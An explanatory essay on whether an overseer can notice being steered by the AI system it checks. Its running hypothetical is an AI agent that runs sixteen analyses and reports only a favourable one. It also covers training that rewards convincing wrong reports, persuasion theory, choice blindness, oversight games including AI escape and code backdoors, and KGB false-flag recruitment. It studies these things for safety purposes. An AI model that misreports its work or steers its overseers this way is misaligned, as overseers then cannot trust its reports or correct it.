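# Can an overseer tell when it is being steered by the system it oversees?

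## What does it mean for an overseer to be steered?

To oversee an AI system is to check what it does, with the ability to stop or correct it. The overseer can be a person, a group or another AI model. Oversight gets harder as systems improve. Bowman and colleagues (2022) call the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs "scalable oversight", a definition repeated in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes work on how less capable systems might oversee more capable ones. An overseer that is less capable than the system cannot redo all the work, so it relies on the system's reports, summaries and answers to questions. The system therefore helps shape the judgment the overseer uses to check it.

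Suppose a farming cooperative has tried out an advisory service on some of its farms and wants to know whether to offer it to all of them. It gives the records to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, writing and running code. The agent has to make four choices, each between two options that a competent statistician could defend. It can measure success as crop per hectare or as crop per dollar of operating costs. It can cover the whole membership or only the farms that enrolled. It can count every farm equally or weight farms by how much they produce. It can compare the results of advised and unadvised farms directly, adjusting for known differences, or compare how much each group changed once the service began. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave professional analysts a task with these choices in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, and Turner (2026) lists the choices in *AI advice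 and expert judgment*.

With two options at each of four points, there are sixteen possible analyses. Suppose the agent runs all sixteen, finds that five favour extending the service and eleven do not, and writes up one of the five. The reviewer, who is competent and in no hurry, reads the report, reruns the code, gets the same numbers and approves. Every statement in the report is true, but it leaves out the other fifteen analyses.

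Choosing the analysis is only one way to steer an overseer. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) separates three layers at which bias can enter: the estimate, the rule for deciding what counts as support, and the narration. The agent could have reported a weaker number and set a looser standard for success, or kept both and written a more favorable summary. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work and the expert still makes the decisions that matter. At the cooperative, the reviewer made the final decision, but the agent had already made the four decisions that determined the outcome.

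### Steering, persuasion, error and lies

An *overseer* is the person, group or AI model whose judgment is used to check a system's work. This includes the cooperative's reviewer and any *judge model*, an AI model that grades or monitors the output of another. *Steering* is moving an overseer's judgment toward an outcome in a way the overseer does not recognise. It can involve false statements or intent, but requires neither. At the cooperative, the agent steers the reviewer toward approving the wider service by selecting one analysis out of sixteen. The reviewer knows that the agent picked a method, but not that the choice decided the answer.

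Whether a judgment has moved depends on a *counterfactual comparison* with the judgment the overseer would have reached without the system's influence, or under a different influence. If the agent had written up one of the other eleven analyses, the reviewer would probably have approved that report too. The service may be good, in which case the approval is correct. But the approval still did not work as a check, because the reviewer would have approved whichever report arrived.

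*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses "steering" in the opposite sense, listing it among the things that overseers do to agents.

Open persuasion differs from steering in what the overseer can see. If the agent had written that sixteen analyses were defensible, that five favoured extension, and why it trusted one of those five, the reviewer could have weighed its reasons and disagreed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines rational persuasion as having transparent goals and succeeding only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that often works covertly. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate influence that bypasses the target's capacity to reason. Steering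 is broader because it can also be unintentional, and it can work through the overseer's reasoning by supplying good arguments for only one side.

One case is close to the line between persuasion and steering. In the trial that Herdağdelen and colleagues designed, each analyst's agent had an *assigned lean*, an option that the experimenters picked at random, and it made the best honest case for that option. This counts as steering on the definition above because the analysts did not know that the side had been picked at random, or that their agent would have argued the other side just as readily. One could still call it persuasion, since the analysts could examine the arguments.

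Honest errors also affect an overseer's judgments, but not consistently in one direction. An agent that misreads a column will sometimes make the service look better than it is and sometimes worse. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) makes a related distinction between incidental influence, such as random chance, and influence that shows a systematic pattern. A single report rarely reveals a pattern, so an overseer who finds one mistake usually cannot tell whether it is incidental or systematic. A bug that always lost the records of failing farms would bias every report in the same direction even though nobody intended it, and for the overseer's purposes it counts as steering.

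A lie is a statement the speaker knows is false, such as a claim that 400 farms took part when the records show 260. Lies can be used to steer an overseer, but a checker can contradict them. The cooperative's report contains no false statements. Economists have formally worked out how much a sender can influence a receiver just by choosing which true information to provide.

### Steering without intent

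Nothing in the definition requires the agent to want anything. Many AI models learn partly from approval: people, or a model trained to predict their ratings, score the outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Let *c* be the share of a model's reports that are correct, *p* the chance that a reviewer approves a correct report, and *q* the chance that the reviewer approves a wrong one. At one point per approval, the average reward is

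*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

The share of reports a reviewer approves is *cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*, where *c* is the share of reports that are correct, *p* is the approval rate for correct reports, and *q* is the approval rate for wrong ones. Training can raise overall approval by making more reports correct or by making the wrong ones more convincing. Each percentage point added to *c* raises approval by *p* − *q* points, and each point added to *q* raises it by 1 − *c* points. Suppose half the reports on a hard task are correct, and the reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Adding a point to *c* then raises approval by 0.3 points, while adding a point to *q* raises it by 0.5. If both are equally easy to learn, training rewards convincing wrong reports more than it rewards correctness. Any habits of selection, layout or tone that happened to accompany approval also become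 more common, even if nothing in the process plans to mislead. The worse the reviewer is at telling right from wrong, the smaller *p* − *q* becomes, and the less training rewards correct work.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) hypothesizes that an imperfect reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leads a model to exploit the weaknesses of the people who evaluate it. The paper compares this with a reward given only for correct answers. In the formula, that fixes *p* at 1 and *q* at 0, so sounding plausible does not increase the reward. But giving such a reward requires already knowing the answers, and an overseer of a more capable system tends not to know them.

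*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) sorts manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and ties the incentive to the system's power over people. A system whose outputs hardly affect anyone has little incentive to change minds, but one that can easily influence the people its reward depends on will often have such an incentive. A model trained on reviewers' approval is in that position.

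Whether a system intends to steer its overseer matters more for choosing a remedy than for defining steering. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* reports a proposal to define intent by behaviour, under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its conduct affects some objective. If the steering is only a habit, it will not change when the overseer adds a new check, so the check has a fair chance of exposing it, but a system that plans may adapt to the check.

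### Four questions about noticing

Asking whether the reviewer "could have known" runs together several questions with different answers.

One question is whether the overseer notices the steering at the time. The cooperative's reviewer has the report and any doubts it raises to go on. Those doubts count as noticing only if they arise more often about steered reports than about clean ones. Being equally wary of every report does not count.

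Whether the overseer can find out later depends on what the agent's log contains. If it contains all sixteen analyses, the reviewer can count them next month. If the agent logged only one, or habitually went straight to a favourable analysis and never ran the rest, the reviewer can find out only by redoing the work. Passi and Singh treat real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing as separate practices, and either can fail without the other. By the time an audit succeeds, the cooperative may have spent the money, but the cooperative can still change how much it trusts the agent.

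A third party may be better placed than the overseer to detect steering, depending on what it can see. An outside statistician who receives only the final report has no advantage over the reviewer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) points out that standard methodological review evaluates whether an analysis is valid given the path taken, but often cannot determine whether that path was selected from many for its result. An auditor with the whole record has a better chance. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), an AI auditor reads the full transcript of each run, including code and intermediate outputs. Someone who compares many reviewers can also find evidence of steering that no single review contains. If each reviewer's agent is randomly assigned an option to favour, and the approvals track the assignment, then the agents are influencing the approvals,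 even if each approval looks reasonable. An experimenter's success in detecting steering is therefore poor evidence that the people in the experiment could have detected it.

Noticing the steering may not protect the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer who suspects that the agent leans toward extension still has only the agent's analysis, and doesn't know how far to discount it. The reviewer may reject a sound report, or may approve anyway because every step is defensible. Protection can also come without noticing. If the reviewer always picks two of the sixteen analyses at random and has someone else run them, at least one result will be unfavourable eleven times out of twelve in this example, even if the reviewer suspects nothing.

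### Detection rates, false alarms and base rates

A claim that an overseer can notice steering needs at least two numbers, and usually three. The counts below are invented results for a method of spotting steered reports, tested on a thousand reports.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered reports | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean reports | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All reports | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

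The *detection rate* is the share of real cases that the method catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases examined that are real, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

A detection rate means little unless it is compared with the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who flags every report detects 100% of the steering, and one who flags reports by tossing a coin detects half, but in each case the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is zero.

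Overall accuracy is also misleading. A reviewer who never flags a report catches nothing, yet is right on 950 reports in 1,000, while the method in the table is right on 895.

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of all reports that are steered. Of the 135 flagged reports, only 40 are steered, about 30%, so most flags are wrong even though the method is fairly good. With detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With the same method, that share rises to about 89% if half the reports are steered and falls to about 7% if one in a hundred is. An experimenter can set the base rate at one half for convenience, but an overseer at work does not know it and cannot learn it by counting flags, because that count leaves out the steered reports the method missed and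 includes its false alarms.

### Handlers, sources and unwitting agents

Intelligence services have dealt with a version of this problem for far longer than AI developers have. A *source*, also called an asset or agent (not in the software sense), is a person who supplies a service with information. A *handler*, or case officer, is the intelligence officer who directs a source and judges the source's reports. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes case officers as the collectors of human intelligence, which is intelligence that comes from people. *Asset validation* is the process of checking whether a source is genuine and reliable. A *controlled source* reports what the opposing service chooses, and is usually a double agent, who pretends to work for one service while working for its opponent.

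An *unwitting agent* serves an intelligence service or other sponsor without knowing it. In *false-flag recruitment*, a related practice, the recruiter misleads people about which sponsor they will work for, so they know they are working for somebody but are mistaken about whom.

A spy's handler usually cannot visit the place the spy reports on, and knows it largely through the reports they have to judge. The cooperative's reviewer is in much the same position with the fifteen analyses that the agent left out. One limit of the comparison is that an overseer can run an AI model again on the same task, which a handler cannot do with a spy. The comparison is still close enough that Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, calls for an "AI counterintelligence" that would detect when a trusted AI system misuses access it legitimately holds.

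The reviewer also resembles an unwitting agent. A competent person has signed a recommendation that the system selected, and the cooperative's members will give it as much weight as the reviewer's own judgment.

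## Why might a careful overseer fail to notice?

The cooperative's reviewer was competent, took their time and reran the code, but still approved one analysis picked out of sixteen. More care of the same kind would not have helped. A sender can influence a perfectly rational judge using only true information. People also have poor access to what influenced their own decisions, so a reviewer cannot rely on introspection to detect steering. And an overseer may lack the skill to find what a more capable system has hidden. Solving one of these problems would not solve the others.

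### Moving a rational judge with true information

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows which investigation he chose and that he chose it to get as many convictions as possible.

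With no investigation, she acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Incriminated | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 100 |

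When the investigation clears a defendant, the judge knows that the defendant is innocent. When it incriminates one, Bayes' rule gives her the probability of guilt:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

At exactly 50% the judge is indifferent, and by assumption she convicts. To avoid relying on this assumption, the prosecutor could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people, and the judge would then strictly prefer to convict. Either way, she convicts about 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

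Each conviction is rational because, given an incriminating result, acquitting would be wrong at least as often. The judge cannot recover information that the investigation never produced. The prosecutor has raised the conviction rate from zero to 60% without making her any more accurate. If she acquitted everyone without an investigation, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With the investigation, she correctly acquits 40 and correctly convicts 30, which is also 70.

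Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% chance of guilt she started with. She ends up certain of innocence 40% of the time and thinks guilt is 50% likely the other 60%, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The prosecutor leaves her certain of innocence in cases he was going to lose anyway, and makes her just suspicious enough to convict in the rest.

More generally, if the judge starts at belief *m* and convicts at a threshold *t* above it, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can reach is *m*/*t*. A judge who demanded 90% certainty would convict at most 33% of the time, barely more than under a perfect investigation. A strict standard therefore limits the prosecutor's advantage but doesn't remove it. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still gains when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, provided he doesn't underestimate her aversion. If he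 designs his investigation for a 50% threshold and hers is 60%, she acquits everyone.

The prosecutor can gain by choosing the investigation only because the judge must make a yes-or-no decision. If the judge could instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same under every investigation, and the prosecutor would gain nothing by choosing among them. An overseer who must approve or reject is in the same position as the judge.

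This judge recognises exactly what the prosecutor is doing, so strictly speaking nobody is steering her. But her case shows that fully knowing a sender's aims and method may not make her judgment a better check. The cooperative's agent could do what the prosecutor does by choosing a method of analysis that gives a favourable result whenever the advisory service works and often when it doesn't. If it chose that method before seeing any results, it would have no unfavourable result to hide. The reviewer is worse off than the judge, because nobody tells them how lenient the method is.

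Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that this is the most a sender can gain from a rational receiver through any form of communication, whether or not the sender can commit to a method in advance. This limit protects only a receiver who allows for how the evidence was produced. If a reviewer takes each report at face value, an agent that can pick the best of sixteen analyses can win approval whenever at least one is favourable.

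### When silence counts against the sender

Economists had already found a reason for optimism about selective reporting. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In an *equilibrium*, each side does the best it can given what the other does. Milgrom also requires that the buyer would act in his own interest on any report he might receive, which rules out a buyer who simply resolves to ignore the salesman. In every equilibrium that meets this requirement, if the buyer can detect withholding, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman.

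Suppose the cooperative's agent can prove how many of its sixteen analyses favour extending the service, and it aims to make the reviewer's estimate of that number as high as possible. Before the report arrives, the reviewer considers every number from 0 to 16 equally likely. If the agent gives no number, the reviewer guesses the average, which is 8, so an agent with 9 or more does better by disclosing. The reviewer then takes silence to mean 8 or fewer, with an average of 4, so an agent with 5 to 8 discloses too. The reasoning repeats until only an agent with no favourable analyses gains nothing by disclosing. The real agent had five favourable analyses, so it would have had to disclose in the second round.

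This argument, which economists call unravelling, needs several conditions. One is that the receiver can tell when something is missing. Milgrom points out that his buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". The cooperative's reviewer can verify the code in front of them, but rerunning it does not show whether the agent ran any other code. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists other obstacles, including costs of disclosure and uncertainty about whether the sender has any evidence. An AI agent can easily create that uncertainty by going straight to a favourable method, because it then has no other results to disclose.

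The receiver must also be able to take in what the sender discloses. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can absorb only some of the data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favourable part. The buyer allows for this by assuming that whatever he hasn't seen is no better than the worst item he was shown, but he still learns less than he would from the full data. An overseer who reads a system's summary because the full record is too long faces the same limit, even if that record is available.

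A suspicious overseer also needs to know which outcome the system favours. Milgrom's buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell more, so he knows what silence is likely to hide. The analysts in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues did not know which option their agent had been told to favour, so they could not have known which evidence was missing. Unravelling can fail even when the sender's interests are plain. Ali and colleagues give the example of a customer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. If she proves the exact figure, the monopolist charges her that much, so she has no reason to be precise. They show that in settings like this, voluntary disclosure can get arbitrarily close to any outcome a designed investigation could produce.

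An approve-or-reject decision creates a similar problem, because an agent with an excellent case may have no reason to prove how good it is. Suppose the reviewer approves if they expect at least nine of the sixteen analyses to favour the service, and the agent proves only that at least two do. If every agent with two or more favourable analyses sends that same message, the reviewer expects an average of (2 + 16)/2 = 9 and rationally approves. An agent with sixteen gains nothing by adding detail, so the agent with five is approved too.

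A more suspicious reviewer could read "at least two" as exactly two, and reject. Agents with nine or more would then have to prove that they have that many, and the agent with five would be rejected. Both patterns are equilibria, so the outcome depends partly on how the reviewer usually reads vague statements. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) identifies when a sender limited to verifiable messages can do as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, if the receiver chooses among finitely many actions.

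Recent papers differ on how much a sender loses when nobody can hold them to one investigation. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that a sender who privately chooses both what to investigate and what to reveal can still get the full persuasion payoff when the receiver has a suitable punishing action available. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that the sender gets the full payoff in every equilibrium if the receiver is certain what type of sender they face, but that in many settings enough uncertainty about the type keeps the payoff lower. An overseer may therefore benefit from being unsure how much a system could have tried and left out, if that uncertainty makes the overseer harder to satisfy.

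Real receivers are often too easily satisfied. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people played a simple disclosure game. As expected, senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. The cooperative's reviewer may wait years to learn whether the service worked, and may never learn if they reject it. The optimistic result applies best to an overseer with a complete record, a known direction of bias and quick feedback, all of which the reviewer lacks.

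### Why people cannot see what moved them

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a report may also fail to notice how it affects their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments. In one of their studies, passers-by in a shop chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. About 40% chose the rightmost pair and only 12% the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories about why people choose things, and mistake this for observing their own minds.

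Critics have narrowed that conclusion. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task, even if their later explanations are unreliable. Newell and Shanks (2014), in a review of unconscious influences on decisions, questioned whether position was the immediate cause of the shoppers' choices. If shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the last pair they examined, then the order mattered, and the experimenters had asked about the wrong thing. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that the question was unfair because each shopper had seen only one arrangement, while the experimenters could see the effect by comparing many people.

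Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people would notice a much cruder intervention. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes people who said afterwards that they had been suspicious. Many participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

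The effect extends beyond faces. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) secretly switched jams and teas that shoppers had just tasted and chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. In a 2013 study, the team altered participants' answers to a political questionnaire before a Swedish general election, and the participants corrected only about 22% of the changes.

These experiments are limited evidence about steering, because the experimenters falsified the record of choices that participants had already made. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet out of politeness, or not cared enough about a photograph to object. The blindness can also be reduced. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of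 the swaps among those choices. An overseer who writes down their reasons before seeing any summary of them might therefore catch a system that later misstates those reasons. But unlike the participants, the cooperative's reviewer has no memory of an earlier judgment to compare with the report.

People also think they are less biased than others. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), who named this the *bias blind spot*, found that students rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than their classmates or the average American. In a follow-up, students rated themselves on various qualities and then read about the tendency to rate oneself too favourably. Of those who had rated themselves above average, 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward,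 where they find no sign of bias. Comparisons with an average cannot show that any particular student was wrong, since some people are less biased than most. Intelligence does not seem to help, since West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as other people's.

The closest match to the cooperative's reviewer is an estate agent valuing a house. Northcraft and Neale (1987) let agents in Tucson, Arizona, tour a house and gave them packets of information that differed only in the listing price. Agents who saw the lowest price, $65,900, valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw the highest, $83,900, at about $75,200. An $18,000 difference in listing price therefore moved the average valuation by about $7,400. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) recounts that the agents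 had seven to nine years of experience on average, and that the price influenced them as much as it influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

The agents had some reason to move their valuations towards the listing price, because in a real market it usually contains some information about what a house is worth. The study also used small groups of agents from one city. Neither point explains why the agents denied the influence. Experts can also be swayed by numbers that contain no information. Requarth describes German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and who gave longer sentences after higher rolls.

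A warning may not help much either. In an experiment by Fogg and Nass (1997), which Requarth also describes, a computer praised people during a guessing game. The experimenters told some of them explicitly and repeatedly that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had played, but they still rated their own performance higher than people who received neutral feedback did.

The estate agents could not have detected the listing price's influence by being more honest with themselves. That influence is the difference between the valuation an agent gave and the one the same agent would have given at another listing price. Each agent saw only one price and gave one valuation, so they could not make that comparison. A researcher can estimate the average difference by giving different prices to different agents. Looking inward gives an agent only the reasons for the valuation they reached,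 such as the kitchen or the street. Those reasons may be genuine, and most of them would have been available at either price. Smith and Miller were right that it is unfair to ask people how much a piece of information influenced them, but an overseer has to answer that question.

Overseers can reject bad suggestions and still miss this kind of influence. Requarth distinguishes noticing that a suggestion is wrong from noticing that one's sense of the whole problem has shifted. The cooperative's reviewer could have corrected every weak sentence in the report without asking why it measured success by crop per hectare. Writing down a preferred method before opening the report would give reviewers a partial basis for comparison, at least if they knew which choices there were to make. There is little direct evidence on how months of such work affect overseers. According to Requarth, as of May 2026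 nobody had tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to look for shifts in their thinking that they hadn't detected.

### When the system is more capable

An overseer who has the complete record and distrusts their own impressions may still be unable to find the problem, because the system that produced the record is better at the task than they are. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this difference in ability matters. They treat oversight as a game between two AI models, a Guard that tries to catch or contain its opponent and a usually more capable Houdini that tries to get past the Guard.

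The researchers rate the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind. Each model gets separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. It also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues assume that skill in a game is flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general capability, and levels off once the model plays as well as anyone can. If that line is steeper for Guards than for Houdinis, oversight at any given gap in general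 capability gets easier as both become more capable.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested four games and used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system (the Houdini) had a general rating 400 points above that of the starting overseer (the Guard).

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
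| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right, without the source text | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The 51.7% in Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

The estimates already assume that the overseer has help from *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, and the table gives the success rate with the best number of steps. Splitting the gap into smaller steps helps when the game favours Guards. Suppose that both kinds of skill rise one point for each point of general capability, that Guards have a 400-point head start at equal capability, and that the final Houdini's general rating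 is 800 points above the first Guard's. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time (0.76⁴). Without the head start, adding steps lowers the chain's success rate.

These figures are less precise than they look. The models that Engels and colleagues tested in early 2025 spanned only 274 points of general rating, so every estimate at 400 points extrapolates beyond the data. This matters most in Backdoor Code, where even the strongest Houdinis tested did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. The 10% estimate depends on Houdinis continuing to improve faster than Guards. More capable models did produce more working backdoors, but each working backdoor was no more likely to escape the Guard than one from a weaker model. The result is therefore evidence that capable models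 write better code, but only weak evidence that they are better at hiding things.

Backdoor Code also cannot measure false alarms, because every program the Guard examines contains a backdoor. A Guard that flagged every program would therefore never lose.

All four games leave out much of what makes steering hard to notice. The Guard in Mafia or Wargames knows that it has an opponent, and the reviewer in Backdoor Code knows what kind of fault to look for. The cooperative's reviewer had no reason to suspect an opponent or that kind of fault. Debate assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. In these respects the games may make oversight too easy. But the researchers instructed the models to play deceptive roles, and doing well in a story about escaping is different from escaping. They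 also note that their planted backdoors were often obvious to people. So the games do not establish how often a real overseer would fail at any particular gap.

The levelling-off in their model may be more useful than the percentages. In noughts and crosses, a vastly more capable opponent has no advantage over someone who already plays perfectly. The same is true of some checks, since the cooperative's reviewer can rerun the agent's code and compare the numbers as well as any system could. But there is no obvious point at which greater capability stops helping in judging whether the agent chose the right one of sixteen defensible analyses, and the steering took place in that choice.

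## How have people been recruited without knowing whom they served?

The cooperative's reviewer signed a recommendation without knowing that the agent had already decided the answer. Governments have long put people in a similar position deliberately. Records of some of these operations show what the recruits believed, what could have made them suspicious, and how the truth came out.

People who don't know whom they serve differ in how much else they know. A courier may not know who is paying, what the parcel is for, or what is inside it. An Austrian official who worked for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, knew that he was spying but was wrong about which country he was spying for. A self-defence instructor in New York taught real classes for a client that was secretly Russian.

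In the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2013), Randy Burkett describes how a case officer normally recruits an agent. The officer finds somebody with access to what the service needs, assesses their motives and weaknesses, builds a relationship, makes the offer, and then trains and directs them. Small favours create a sense of obligation, and people who agree to one small request are more likely to agree to the next. Burkett also reproduces wartime advice to American recruiters to let the other person make the first concrete suggestions. Unwitting recruitment follows much the same steps, except that the offer is false or never comes.

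### False flags

In a false-flag recruitment, the sponsor works out whom the target would be willing to help, finds a recruiter who can pass as that party's representative, and has the recruiter build trust before asking for anything secret. The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* (2018) summarises a 1988 KGB study on infiltrating American offices in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia, where US staff had strict instructions to avoid Soviet citizens outside their duties. The study recommended choosing a false sponsor to suit each target. Palestinian employees might help a Palestinian organisation, a lonely or hard-up secretary might help a bank or an oil company, and local staff might help their own country's security service because they felt they had no choice.

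Two KGB officers, A.A. Fabrichnikov and L.M. Danilin, described one such operation at length in 1965, and The Interpreter's *Summaries of Newly Obtained KGB Training Manuals* (2019) outlines it in English. The target, Hans Adolf Baumgarten, was a young foreign-affairs adviser in the Austrian president's office. The KGB had first tried to recruit him for the Soviet Union, but he refused, saying he respected the country but did not love it. His father came from Bavaria and he thought well of West Germany, so the KGB tried again, this time pretending to recruit him for West Germany.

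It used an agent code-named Safo, an ethnic German from the Soviet Union who had worked his way into West German intelligence. Safo met Baumgarten and his wife at an Alpine hotel, later arranged to run into them at the opera, and was soon invited to their home. He then published four newspaper articles that drew on what Baumgarten had told him. The articles gave him an excuse to offer Baumgarten money and to suggest that Baumgarten write pieces that Safo would publish as his own. This gave the two men a reason to meet regularly and to hide the meetings from Baumgarten's employer. Safo waited until then to ask him to spy for West Germany. Baumgarten was angry at the trick, but he agreed for pay equal to half his government salary.

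The disguise limited what the KGB could get from Baumgarten. It wanted to know about Austrian policy towards the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, but too many questions on that subject would have made him wonder who was asking, so most of his information concerned Austrian attitudes to Germany. After Safo had spent a year complaining to him about West German intelligence, a KGB colonel joined the two men at a safe house, where he and Safo told Baumgarten that his reports had gone to the Soviet Union. Even then they lied to him, claiming that Safo had changed sides when he had worked for the Soviets all along. After five hours Baumgarten reluctantly agreed to continue, but he then missed meetings and spent five days in bed.

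In one of the shorter cases in the 1988 study, the KGB had secretly recruited "M", a counterintelligence officer in a North African country. M then recruited "K", a technical employee at the American consulate, supposedly to work for the local service. K helped with a technical operation, apparently to plant hidden equipment. The Americans later found the hiding places but could not connect them to the Soviet Union, and K was too afraid of the local service to tell them about M. In another case, an American secretary, "L", gave information to what she thought was a European firm. She stopped when she had the prospect of a good marriage and lost interest in the recruiter.

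Checking the recruiter's credentials would not have helped K or Baumgarten, because M really was a counterintelligence officer and Safo did work for West German intelligence. Baumgarten could have learned more by contacting West German intelligence through somebody else, because Safo had told his superiors there that Baumgarten had refused to help, and had given them a doctored tape to prove it. But spies have good reasons not to make enquiries. All three accounts rest on the KGB's own description of its work, and its officers had some reason to make their operations look clever.

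### Front organisations

A front organisation has a stated purpose that its members may sincerely pursue. The sponsor creates the organisation or funds an existing one, and tells only a few people at the top about its role.

From the early 1950s until 1967, the CIA secretly funded the US National Student Association through foundations, largely so that American students could compete with Soviet-backed groups abroad. The CIA told selected officers about the funding. These officers had to promise secrecy and became known as "witting". Most of the staff, and the students they represented, thought the association was independent.

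Michael Wood, who ran fundraising for the US National Student Association, noticed something odd about its money and objected that the president, Philip Sherburne, kept him away from certain foundations. He learned why only when Sherburne told him that the CIA was secretly funding the association. Wood took the story to *Ramparts* magazine, which exposed the arrangement in 1967.

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company in St Petersburg, created fronts much more cheaply by running social media accounts under false American identities. Special Counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report for the U.S. Department of Justice describes "Black Matters US", which posed as a grassroots group to recruit Black activists. In February 2017 another front, "Black Fist", hired the New York instructor to teach African Americans to protect themselves when police stopped them, and the classes themselves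 could be genuine.

### Paid tasks with an innocent explanation

A sponsor can also hire people directly and give them a harmless reason for the work. The recruiter typically starts with a small paid job and asks for slightly more each time, so each task resembles the ones before it.

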